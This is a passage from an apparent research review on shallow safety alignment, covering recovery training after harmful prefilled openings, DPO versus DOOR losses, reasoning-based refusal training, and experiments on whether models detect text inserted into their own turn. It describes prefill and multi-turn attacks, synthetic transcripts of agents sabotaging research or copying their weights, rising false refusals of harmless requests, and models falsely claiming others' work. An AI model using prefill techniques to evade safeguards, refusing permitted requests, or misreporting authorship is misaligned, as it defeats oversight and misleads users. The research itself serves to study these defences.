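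This doesn't look shallow, and the cancellation argument may explain why. When training lowers the probability of a harmful answer, the balance between upward and downward pushes on a token's probability is unstable. Once a token is rarer in the model than in the rejected answers, the average push makes it rarer still. But the measurement tracks only the exact tokens of given answers, and a model could make all of them unlikely by shifting probability to other harmful wording. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model switches from a harmful answer to a refusal.

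In models that reason before they answer, safety training can change the probabilities well beyond the first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to assess a request, commit to a decision and only then respond. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that stated the decision, and then gradually vanished. The part of the output that the user wants therefore remains much the same in both versions.

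*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models with rewards that a program can check, reports the clearest exception. On a safety dataset, the trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer. It stayed very low on a general dataset, so a broad change in style is an unlikely explanation. How far this contradicts Qi and colleagues depends on whether the safety dataset's text consists of harmful answers or the model's own careful reasoning. If it consists of harmful answers, the high divergence would mean that training had changed what the model does after a harmful opening. Otherwise, it would show only that the model now reasons differently from the base model, and the model might continue a harmful answer as readily as before.

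All of these measurements come from open models, since outsiders can't compare a commercial model with its base unless the developer gives access to both.

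## Training models to turn back after a harmful opening

Ordinary safety data rarely shows a model what to write once a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues tried to fill this gap with "safety recovery examples", which consist of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a refusal.

### Recovery examples

Let $x$ be the request, $h$ a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. Ordinary refusal training raises the probability of $r$ straight after $x$. Recovery training also raises it after the first $k$ tokens of $h$, by minimising

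$$-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

In this training, the loss covers only the tokens of the refusal. The harmful opening is context, so the model isn't trained to write it. If the loss covered the opening too, the model would learn to begin harmful answers and then abandon them.

Meta has not published Llama-2's training pipeline, so Qi and colleagues started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned it on 256 examples, each containing a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They also mixed in harmless instructions from a public dataset, paired with answers the model had given before fine-tuning, to keep its ordinary behaviour from changing.

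After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues then gave both versions the opening tokens of harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests and let them continue.

| Tokens of the harmful answer supplied | Harmful results, original model | Harmful results, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
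| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model lost little general usefulness. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test could easily miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The table doesn't give return rates directly, because the other 95% or more may include answers that drifted off the subject or gave partial help. Still, training on a few hundred examples turned a model that usually continued harmful text into one that rarely did. The mechanical account predicts this change, whereas on Freud's account the model should have resisted before anyone trained it to.

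### Why preference training can make refusals rarer

DPO can make a model less likely to refuse after a harmful opening, even though it trains on pairs in which the refusal is the preferred answer and the harmful text is the rejected one. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured the average log-probability of refusal tokens after such an opening and found that DPO left it lower than in the original model.

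The loss function allows this. For one pair, it is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_r - \beta \log \rho_h\big)$$

Here $\rho_r$ is the refusal's current probability divided by its probability in the reference model, $\rho_h$ is the same ratio for the harmful answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how $\rho_r$ compares with $\rho_h$, so it goes down even when both the refusal and the harmful answer become less likely, as long as the harmful answer's probability falls further.

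Suppose training lowers the probability of the refusal from 10% to 5% and that of the harmful answer from 50% to 0.5%. Then $\rho_r$ is 0.5 and $\rho_h$ is 0.01. With β at 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the refusal is now half as likely. The probability of all other text rises from 40% to 94.5%, and the loss does not penalize this increase.

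The DPO loss allows the refusal to become less likely during training, but does not cause this by itself. If every text had its own independent score, each DPO step would raise the refusal's score and lower the harmful answer's, making the refusal more likely. But a real network uses the same weights for all texts, so Zhao and colleagues point out that an update may also raise the scores of other texts, and the refusal then loses probability to them.

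The refusal also gets less and less support as training goes on. DPO multiplies the push on its score by

$$w = \frac{\rho_h^{\beta}}{\rho_r^{\beta} + \rho_h^{\beta}}$$

This factor starts at 0.5 and has already fallen to 0.12 in the example, so training has nearly stopped raising the probability of a refusal, even though that probability is still only 5%.

The proposed replacement, DOOR, splits the comparison into two terms. The recovery loss improves only when the refusal becomes more likely, while NPO, the unlearning loss, is applied to the harmful answer. The recovery loss's push on the refusal no longer depends on how unlikely the harmful answer has become. It weakens only as the refusal approaches certainty, so a refusal with a 5% probability still gets about 95% of the full push.

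A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that shift an answer toward refusal, such as "cannot". Each refusal token's weight is the ratio of its probability in a model already trained for safety to its probability in the reference model, raised to the power 1/τ. With τ at 5, as in the main experiments, a token with a probability of 1% in the reference model and 50% in the safety-trained model gets a weight of about 2.2, while a token with the same probability in both gets a weight of 1.

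Zhao and colleagues tested these methods by supplying openings of 3 to 25 tokens and counting harmful results.

| Training | Harmful results, Llama-3-8B | Harmful results, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on recovery examples | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Most of the advantage over DPO comes from plain fine-tuning on recovery examples, the method of Qi and colleagues. The unlearning term adds 1.6 percentage points on Llama and 0.1 on Gemma. The training examples matter as well as the loss, because DPO also did better when its data included harmful openings.

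DPO more than halved the rate of harmful results while making the measured refusals less likely. Harmful answers can therefore become rarer without the model turning back to refusing more often, since it can also move to text that neither helps nor refuses. DPO lowered Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 53.6% to 47.8%, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the shift towards unintended text caused the drop. However, they measured the probability of only the refusals in the training data, and the model may have refused in other words.

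### Deciding before the answer

Recovery examples take effect only after harmful text has appeared, whereas *ShallowDefend* puts the safety decision before the answer. The model writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a label, REFUSE or COMPLY, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the correct label, which the researchers know because they built each conversation from either a harmful or a harmless request. The model must write a reply to earn the reward, but no judge has to read it.

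Across five sets of harmful multi-turn conversations, the average share of safe replies rose after training from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. With the same instructions but no training, the shares were 66.3% and 71.8%. Removing the label while keeping the assessment reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried.

The training also greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, Llama's refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%. On a second such benchmark, both trained models refused more than half the requests. The paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest, but that description is hard to accept for an assistant that ordinary people use.

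*ShallowDefend* also tested whether a model that has decided to refuse still does so when its reply begins with harmful text. The researchers fixed the label at REFUSE, supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply to each of 104 requests, and let the model continue. Models that had the instructions but no training lost most of their safety after a few tokens. The trained Llama stayed largely safe after short openings and became gradually less safe as the openings grew longer. The trained Qwen was only slightly safer than the untrained one, and after longer openings the two were about equally safe.

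For Qwen, adding training to the instructions raised the rate of safe replies in the harmful conversations from 71.8% to 93.4%, but did very little to improve what the model wrote after a harmful opening. This is good evidence that developers can make a model less likely to start a harmful answer without teaching it to turn back.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on reasoning before the answer, but scores more of it. After the model is warmed up on 100 examples, GPT-4o grades each of its responses on whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe help. Young's proof implies that under a single harm score, a model gains nothing by turning back once it has received the worst mark. Separate grades avoid some of this problem, because a model that has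 written something harmful in its reasoning can still score higher by refusing in its answer.

On two safety benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 51.7% of the time before this training and 99.0% after it. False refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training lowered false refusals to 22.3% and safe responses to 96.1%.

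The method produced a divergence that was sustained along the response, unlike shallow alignment. But Sun and colleagues tested complete responses to requests and did not make the model continue from a harmful opening, so their results don't show how often it would turn back.

### Harmful text remains after a refusal

A model that refuses after giving three of five dangerous steps has still revealed those three. The rates in the recovery experiments don't show how soon the model turned back. A harmful rate of 2.8% could come from a model that refuses immediately in 97.2% of cases, or from one with a 1.8% chance of turning back at each of the next 200 tokens. The second model would write about 50 more harmful tokens, on average, before turning back. A judge that reserves its worst score for full compliance might rate the two models the same. Researchers could distinguish them by reporting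 the position at which each refusal begins.

Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 method called Backtracking, which trains a model to produce a special reset token when its output has become unsafe and to discard what it has written. This removes the harmful text from the final answer. However, a product that displays each token as soon as the model produces it would already have shown that text to the user, so the protection also depends on holding the output back.

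Starting again brings a small risk of its own. Suppose each attempt begins harmfully with probability $s$, a harmful attempt runs to the end with probability $c$, and otherwise the model resets and tries again with the same probabilities. The chance $P$ of ending with a complete harmful answer satisfies $P = sc + s(1-c)P$, so

$$P = \frac{sc}{1 - s(1-c)}$$

If $s$ is 1% and $c$ is 10%, $P$ is 0.101%, almost the same as the 0.1% for a single attempt. If $s$ is 50% and $c$ is still 10%, retries raise $P$ from 5% to 9.1%. A reset that leaves the model's opening probabilities unchanged is therefore safest in a model that seldom starts harmful answers.

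### General skill or memorised pattern?

In every recovery example, harmful text breaks off and a refusal follows. A model could learn this pattern without learning anything more general about harmful content. The tests so far can't rule that out. Qi and colleagues trained on openings of up to 100 tokens and tested on openings of up to 40, so they didn't test any openings longer than those in training.

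Some results suggest that the learning is narrow. When harmful requests developed gradually over a conversation, DOOR reduced Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful results only from 52.1% to 48.9%, and W-DOOR reduced it to 44.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data lacked long conversations. They also suggest that some needless refusals occur because a random cut may come before the opening contains anything harmful, which teaches the model to refuse after innocent words.

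Both research groups also found that recovery training reduced harmful answers under some other kinds of attack that the training had not included, which suggests broader learning. Part of the benefit may come from those attacks' similarity to the ones used in training, though, because they also work largely by getting a harmful answer started.

A stricter experiment would train on recovery examples about some subjects and test on others, with openings several times longer than any in the training data. If the model had only memorised where refusals tend to appear, it should turn back much less often when openings exceed the trained lengths. *ShallowDefend* reports a decline as openings grow, but its training included no recovery examples, so its results don't show whether models trained on them memorise only position.

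Even a model that had learned to turn back after harmful openings in general would still have the ability to produce harmful content. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmful examples could still make their improved model comply with harmful requests, though in several cases less often than the original model.

### Turning back more often does not mean starting less often

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer in 1,000 of every million replies. At the rates Qi and colleagues measured with 40 tokens supplied, the original model would complete about 570 of them and the retrained model about 45. Retraining would make complete harmful answers nearly 13 times rarer, but there would still be 1,000 harmful openings. That is a large improvement for a long set of instructions, but it may be no improvement for a secret that fits into the first few tokens, such as a name or a price.

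The training of Qi and colleagues also affected how answers began, because half of its safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening. When they sampled answers to the HEx-PHI requests under varied temperature, top-p and top-k settings, the rate of harmful results fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model may have started fewer harmful answers, turned back more often after starting one, or both. Separating these effects would require counting all the answers that begin harmfully, including those that end in a refusal.

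The label in *ShallowDefend* allows something close to this count, because a program can detect a wrong start by checking for COMPLY on a harmful request. The researchers drew 12 samples for each of the 104 requests under different sampling settings, and the trained models practically never produced that label. Even if none of a request's 12 samples has the label, its probability for that request could plausibly be as high as 22%. Pooling all 1,248 samples lowers this limit to about 0.24%, but only for the average over requests, and Angell and colleagues found that the risk can vary enormously between requests.

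## How models treat words placed in their own turn

A model that stops after a harmful opening may be reacting to the harm or to words it would not have written. The recovery experiments can't separate these reactions because their inserted openings were both harmful and unlike what the model would write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, then placed words in the model's turn that argued for the option it normally rejects. Safety training doesn't teach models to avoid blockbuster games, so a model that goes back to indie games isn't making a safety refusal.

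GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked every model seven paraphrases of each question and, for each model, kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Here, a model's "preference" means only that it chose consistently in this way. Eight models accepted inserted text and had enough preferences to test. Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model the paper examines most closely, had 652.

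### Three places to insert text, two things to measure

The researchers inserted text in three places. The inserted reasoning leans towards the rejected option and breaks off mid-sentence, so the model has to finish it before answering. The inserted opening is about the first 25 words of the answer, also cut off mid-sentence. The inserted earlier turn is a complete reply in favour of the rejected option, after which the user asks for one final answer.

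In the main experiment, each model had written the inserted text itself, under instructions to argue for a given option. The text was foreign only in that the model had not produced it in that conversation.

Wang and colleagues measured return and disowning separately, calling them resistance and detection. A model resists if its final position differs from the one in the inserted text, even if it only hedges. To measure detection, the researchers let the model finish its answer, then asked whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier words. The model had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. Detection therefore requires the model to disown the words only when asked, which is easier to elicit than a spontaneous remark that they are not its own.

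A model could score perfectly on inserted text by answering "not me" every time, so the paper reports balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{"not me"}\mid\text{inserted}) + P(\text{"me"}\mid\text{untampered})\big)$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

### Return without disowning, and the reverse

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning that opposed its preference in 48.6% of cases, and detected it with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It never flagged an untampered reply, so this accuracy corresponds to flagging about 35% of the insertions. It flagged inserted openings about as often, but only 9% of inserted earlier turns.

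Returning and disowning often came apart.

| Inserted text | Returned without flagging it | Flagged it but followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Opening of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

In one example, Claude returned to its usual answer without flagging the inserted opening, which praised a weekend in the city. It completed the sentence, added a paragraph about city life and another about the countryside, and then chose the countryside, as it normally did. When asked afterwards, it said that all the words were its own.

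The two measures are related. For inserted reasoning, the published figures imply that Claude both flagged the text and returned in about 24% of cases, and did neither in about 40%. This means it returned in roughly two thirds of the cases it flagged and 38% of those it didn't. But this gap doesn't show that recognising the insertion caused the return, because Claude was asked about the insertion after it had answered. If the reasoning in a reply favoured one option and the conclusion favoured the other, Claude could use the contradiction as a clue. An analysis of Claude's explanations found that it cited such a contradiction in half of the earlier turns it flagged.

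Results from the other models show that neither behaviour requires the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged an insertion but still sometimes returned to their usual choice. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between balanced accuracy at detecting insertions and resistance to them was only 0.08.

Claude's detection rates depend heavily on how it is asked, so the 35% figure, which came from one blunt question, isn't a limit on what it can detect. When Claude could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy for inserted reasoning rose to 96%. When the question didn't mention possible tampering, accuracy fell for every kind of insertion. A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance, but it also made Claude depart more often from replies that nobody had altered. For unaltered earlier turns,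 the rate of such departures rose from 1% to 12%.

### Style drives disowning, preference drives return

Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted text while keeping its stance and arguments, to separate the effect of its wording from that of its message. They also compared insertions that opposed the tested model's preference with ones that agreed with it.

Claude Opus 4.5's odds of detecting an insertion rose 4.7-fold when the text used another model's wording, enough to raise a 10% detection rate to about 34%. The odds rose only 1.7-fold when the text carried an opposing message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded mainly to wording. Among the models that could detect insertions, only Gemini 3 Flash responded to the message and not the wording.

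Resistance showed nearly the opposite pattern. An opposing message multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 across the eight models, while foreign wording had small effects that varied in direction. The message effect follows partly from the definition, because a model can "resist" a text that agrees with it only by abandoning its own usual choice. The lack of a consistent style effect is more informative. If models resisted because the text sounded foreign, rewording should have made them resist more often.

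Two further tests fit this division. In one, Claude returned less often on questions it had answered less consistently, but flagged insertions at about the same rate. In the other, the model writing the insertions was given five of Claude's natural replies to imitate. Detection then fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for openings, while resistance fell by less.

The experiments also included insertions in absurd styles. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of those in pirate dialect, whereas DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 pirate insertions in its turns as its own work. A score near chance for a model like DeepSeek V3 may mean that it cannot use even an obvious clue, or that it can detect insertions but the question did not bring this out.

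When Claude returned to its usual answer, it rarely suggested that someone else had written the inserted text. A language-model judge sorted 596 of these returns into overlapping categories. About 63% contained a mild transition such as "actually" or "on reflection", and 40% gave the usual answer without acknowledging the inserted one. About 27% referred explicitly to the inserted text but sometimes still treated it as Claude's own. In one case, Claude explained that its first answer had leaned towards what sounds good socially.

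### Clues that have little to do with authorship

A model can use a detail of the experiment to correctly identify text it didn't write. The researchers couldn't insert text into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put it in a visible reasoning block in Claude's reply. Claude rarely writes such a block when answering a casual question. In 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, Claude cited an odd structure, usually this block.

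The block can't be the whole explanation, though, because the untampered replies that the paper prints for this condition also contain one. Claude could not have reached 96% accuracy by flagging every reply with a block, so its stated reasons may not reliably show what produced its answers.

Hidden tags caused a worse problem when Wang and colleagues replayed longer transcripts of coding, office tasks and chat. The software that reloaded the transcripts had added the tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The normal viewer didn't show them, but Claude Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags changed Claude's rate of attribution on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

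Some models also claimed good work as their own more readily than bad work. When shown a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 instead answered "not me" almost every time on coding tasks, even for most of its own successful work.

To give every model the same material, the researchers took 198 conversations from public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. The models then rated how suspicious each turn was. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. The original turns weren't written by Claude either, so this experiment tests whether a model can spot a change of author rather than recognise its own writing.

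When the researchers asked the models only to continue these conversations, each of the 14 mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. Counting how often models disown words unprompted would therefore miss nearly all the tampering they could detect when asked.

### Entropy on a model's own text

A model can also respond differently to its own words without any statement about who wrote them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this difference in entropy, the measure of spread that Scholten and colleagues lowered in their unlearning experiments. At one position in a text it is

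$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If a model gives two tokens 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it gives one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06.

Five tuned open models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, answered the same 20 questions on subjects such as vaccines and the French Revolution. The researchers then gave each model all five sets of answers and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This can't be because one model's text is easier to predict, since easier text would have lowered the entropy of all five models' predictions.

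Asvin G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. In their abstract, they extend this to models of different sizes, but when they compared sizes, they found almost no effect in models with about 2 billion parameters. The entropy gap grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters.

Llama's base model showed no such gap. To find out when the gap appears, the researchers followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its published training stages. Its base model also had almost no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without chat format, and reinforcement learning widened the gap.

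The order is surprising because supervised fine-tuning uses example answers from elsewhere, so the model never trains on its own output. As a possible explanation, Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that tuning makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn. The model would then write text that it can predict easily, which would make its next predictions even more confident.

### The surprise signal

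The surprise of a token is $S = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it just before it appeared. A token with a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6.

Llama's hidden states contain patterns that track how surprising the latest token was. Shifting the states towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and shifting them towards low surprise lowered it. Other patterns track entropy itself, but shifting the states along those made almost no difference. Llama therefore seems to use a running record of how unexpected the text is to adjust how confidently it continues.

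To see how large the effect is, they kept the context fixed, appended tokens of different probabilities, and measured the entropy before ($H$) and after. The change approximately followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\cdot\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

A token sampled at temperature 1 has an average surprise of $H$, so $S-H$ is the surprise above that average. The slope $a$ was similar in the base and tuned models. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for the base model and for the tuned model on web text, but strongly negative when the tuned model began a reply in chat format.

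With invented values of $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = -0.3$, a token as surprising as expected would lower the entropy from 0.4 to 0.28, while a token with a surprise of 1.2 would raise it to 0.68. In chat format, then, a tuned model grows more confident by default, but a surprising enough word makes it less confident.

Tuned models also settle on a subject before they write anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and asked similar open questions in seven other areas. In 50 samples per question, the tuned model named fewer different subjects than the base model in every area. They then started the tuned model's answer with "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open question than after a request to describe haggis, and the same held in all eight areas. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract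 and the figure caption both match the result given here.) The base model showed the reverse, so the different wording of the two questions is unlikely to explain the result by itself.

### A separate mechanism for saying so

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a high surprise signal is not what leads Llama-3.1-70B to report that someone else wrote its opening. They told the model that its opening might come from the researchers, let it answer, and then asked who had written the opening.

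A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. After inserting an opening about haggis, the researchers replaced the stored results for the open question about food with those for the request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of between 56% and 99% in the five areas tested. The swap reduced this to below 1% in four areas and 16% in the fifth. When the model had answered the open question without an inserted opening, the same swap made it report an insertion in all eight areas, though the researchers had to vary when they made the swap.

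The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. By then, the entropy effect had already influenced the answer. They also split the swap's effect into the part along the surprise and entropy patterns and the remainder. The part along those patterns left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder changed it as much as the full swap did. So Llama's confidence responds to surprise as it writes, while its verdict depends on a separate comparison it makes when asked.

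The researchers describe this as a comparison between the answer and the model's stored intention, but Llama may instead have compared the answer with the user's question. The swap replaced the whole question with one about haggis, so an answer that began with "haggis" matched it.

### Making a model accept an inserted word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

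Lindsey then repeated the experiment while adding a pattern for the concept of bread to the model's activations as it read the sentence. He found this pattern by recording the activations when a user asked about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. When the pattern was present before the inserted word, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In the published example, it offered a bizarre explanation and then backed away from it. Lindsey still counted this as acceptance, so his measure includes some half-hearted cases.

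The controls make this result stronger evidence than the haggis test that the model draws on something like an earlier plan. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone did not cause it. Planting the right concept after the inserted word did not produce the effect either. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, since the planted concept might have overwritten what it had read.

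The effect peaked in a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Planting a concept about two thirds of the way through had no effect here, although that depth worked best in Lindsey's tests of whether a model can report a planted concept. This suggests that models use several narrow mechanisms rather than one general sense of authorship, as Asvin G. and Lindsey also found. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many of the other Claude models.

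Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares the word in the answer with predictions stored from earlier tokens. If they match, the model accepts the word as its own. This would explain why it can correctly disown some words and wrongly accept others. It would also explain disowning without appealing to Freud's negation, since a mismatch is enough to cause it without repression. The explanation Claude gives after accepting the word is certainly invented, because the experimenter chose the word.

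### When the inserted text is objectionable

Developers don't train models to avoid indie games, haggis or bread. The closest test of safety-related content in these papers is a smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used 331 questions about ethics and AI behaviour. Some were about whether the model would endorse a statement about seeking power or deceiving people, and others were about everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is acceptable to wake a niece for school.

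With inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 turned back from objectionable text in 86.8% of cases, compared with about 49% for harmless preferences. Its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from about 67% to 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Claude disowned the inserted text in essentially none of the 493 cases where it turned back. It broke off abruptly more often, but it blamed a leading question or treated the text as its own mistake, such as by saying it had overthought its first response. A model can therefore have a strong tendency to turn back from objectionable text without recognising that someone else wrote it.

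This result gives Freud's account little support, even though he would also expect more resistance to objectionable text. Claude went back to indie games about half the time after inserted reasoning, although nobody had suppressed the choice of blockbuster games. That rate is the baseline for a tuned model with a settled answer. The rise to 87% could come from a firmer habit. The researchers kept only questions that Claude answered the same way seven times out of seven, but a choice that a model makes 90% of the time passes that filter in 48% of cases, so the remaining preferences could still differ in strength. Training could also be the cause, since Lindsey notes that Anthropic trains its models to withstand inserted text.

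Another experiment used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent sabotages research, copies its own weights to an outside location or does something similarly serious. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them when asked. That rate alone doesn't establish recognition, because the test has no control. A control would require comparable transcripts of serious misconduct that Claude had really produced, and these are hard to obtain. If Claude answered "not me" to 88% of those as well, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance. A high rate of "not me" can occur without recognition, since Opus 4.6 often disowns its own successful code.

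In the same transcripts, models often returned to acceptable behavior. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct in fewer than 10% of cases, although Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48%. A model could count as having returned just by doing the user's legitimate task, so the return rates include models that dropped the misconduct without comment as well as those that objected to it.

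These findings complicate the use of inserted openings to measure how often a model continues refused content. An opening written by another model may differ in style from the tested model's own text and contain many tokens that the tested model rates as improbable. The higher entropy that follows makes unlikely continuations more probable, but the entropy experiments don't show whether it raises the probability of refusals more than that of other text. The model could therefore continue such openings more or less often than harmful openings it samples itself.

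The tokens a model writes usually have low surprise, but refused content can also be an exception. If a model starts a refused answer with a token it gave a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token has a surprise of 9.2 nats even though the model sampled it. The model's earlier activations would not strongly predict the token, as in Lindsey's experiment before he planted the concept.

Next-token probabilities don't depend on who wrote the earlier tokens, so a model that denied writing an inserted copy of this opening would deny writing its own version just as often. The second denial would be false. It would look like Freud's negation, but an ordinary check for unlikely text would be enough to cause it. Researchers could look for such false denials by collecting the rare harmful answers that appear in thousands of samples and asking the model whether it wrote them. None of the three papers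 did this.

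## What DeepSeek's reasoning contains and its answers leave out

A reasoning model can write sensitive material in its reasoning before it answers, so nobody has to insert any. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows its reasoning, so anyone can compare it with the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) made this comparison for 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. They report that sensitive content often appears in the reasoning and that the answer omits or rewords it. This is plausible, but their measurements only partly support it.

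### How the audit compared the two

The 646 topics (360 general themes and 286 specific events) came from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. In February and March 2025, Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a "social issue in China". For comparison, they had it comment on 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and internet censorship in Iran.

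They split each topic into words and counted how many appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

If the topic is "Hong Kong protests" and the reasoning contains both "Hong Kong" and "protests", an answer with only "Hong Kong" scores 50, and one with neither scores zero.

For 12 topics (1.9%), R1 returned neither reasoning nor an answer, which Qiu and colleagues call a hard refusal. Four of these requests produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. Another 72 topics scored zero, which they call semantic divergence. They give the rate as 11.1% of non-empty replies, although 72 is 11.1% of all 646 topics and 11.4% of the 634 left after excluding hard refusals. Specific events scored zero more often than general themes. The rates were highest for legal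 institutions, politics and history.

### What a score of zero can mean

The topic words came from the prompt, and reasoning often begins by restating the question, so finding "protests" in the reasoning doesn't show that R1 knew anything about the protests. A frank answer about "the 2019 demonstrations in the territory" would also score zero, because it uses other words.

The audit doesn't cleanly separate refusal from omission either. It counts only errors and blank replies as hard refusals, so if R1 reasoned about a topic and then wrote "Sorry, I can't answer that", the reply would score zero and count as semantic divergence. Written refusals may be common. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to nine models, and DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time in Chinese. Their questions were different,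 but the gap suggests the audit's 1.9% is a poor estimate of how often DeepSeek's models refuse.

| What happens | How the audit counts it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Error or blank reply | Hard refusal | None, since there is no text to compare |
| On-topic reasoning, then a written refusal | Semantic divergence, if no topic word appears | Return |
| On-topic reasoning, then an answer that avoids the sensitive part | Semantic divergence only if every topic word is gone | Management |
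| A full answer that the app deletes | Not measured | Continuation, followed by outside removal |

An answer that avoids the sensitive part is management because it stays on the subject without repeating what the reasoning stated. Pan and Xu give an example, though without any reasoning to compare it with. Asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Freud might have called that phrase a substitute, but it could equally be the usual official wording.

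### The words that disappeared

Qiu and colleagues also looked for partial omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. They then compared that reply word by word with R1's actual answer.

| Word | Topics | R1 used it less than V3 | R1 used it more than V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Themes | 77 | 29 |
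| Analysis | Themes | 65 | 13 |
| China | Themes | 220 | 84 |
| Oversight | Events | 18 | 5 |
| Participation | Events | 19 | 5 |
| Innovation | Themes | 17 | 49 |
| Enhance | Themes | 23 | 55 |
| Face (as in "face a problem") | Themes | 10 | 20 |

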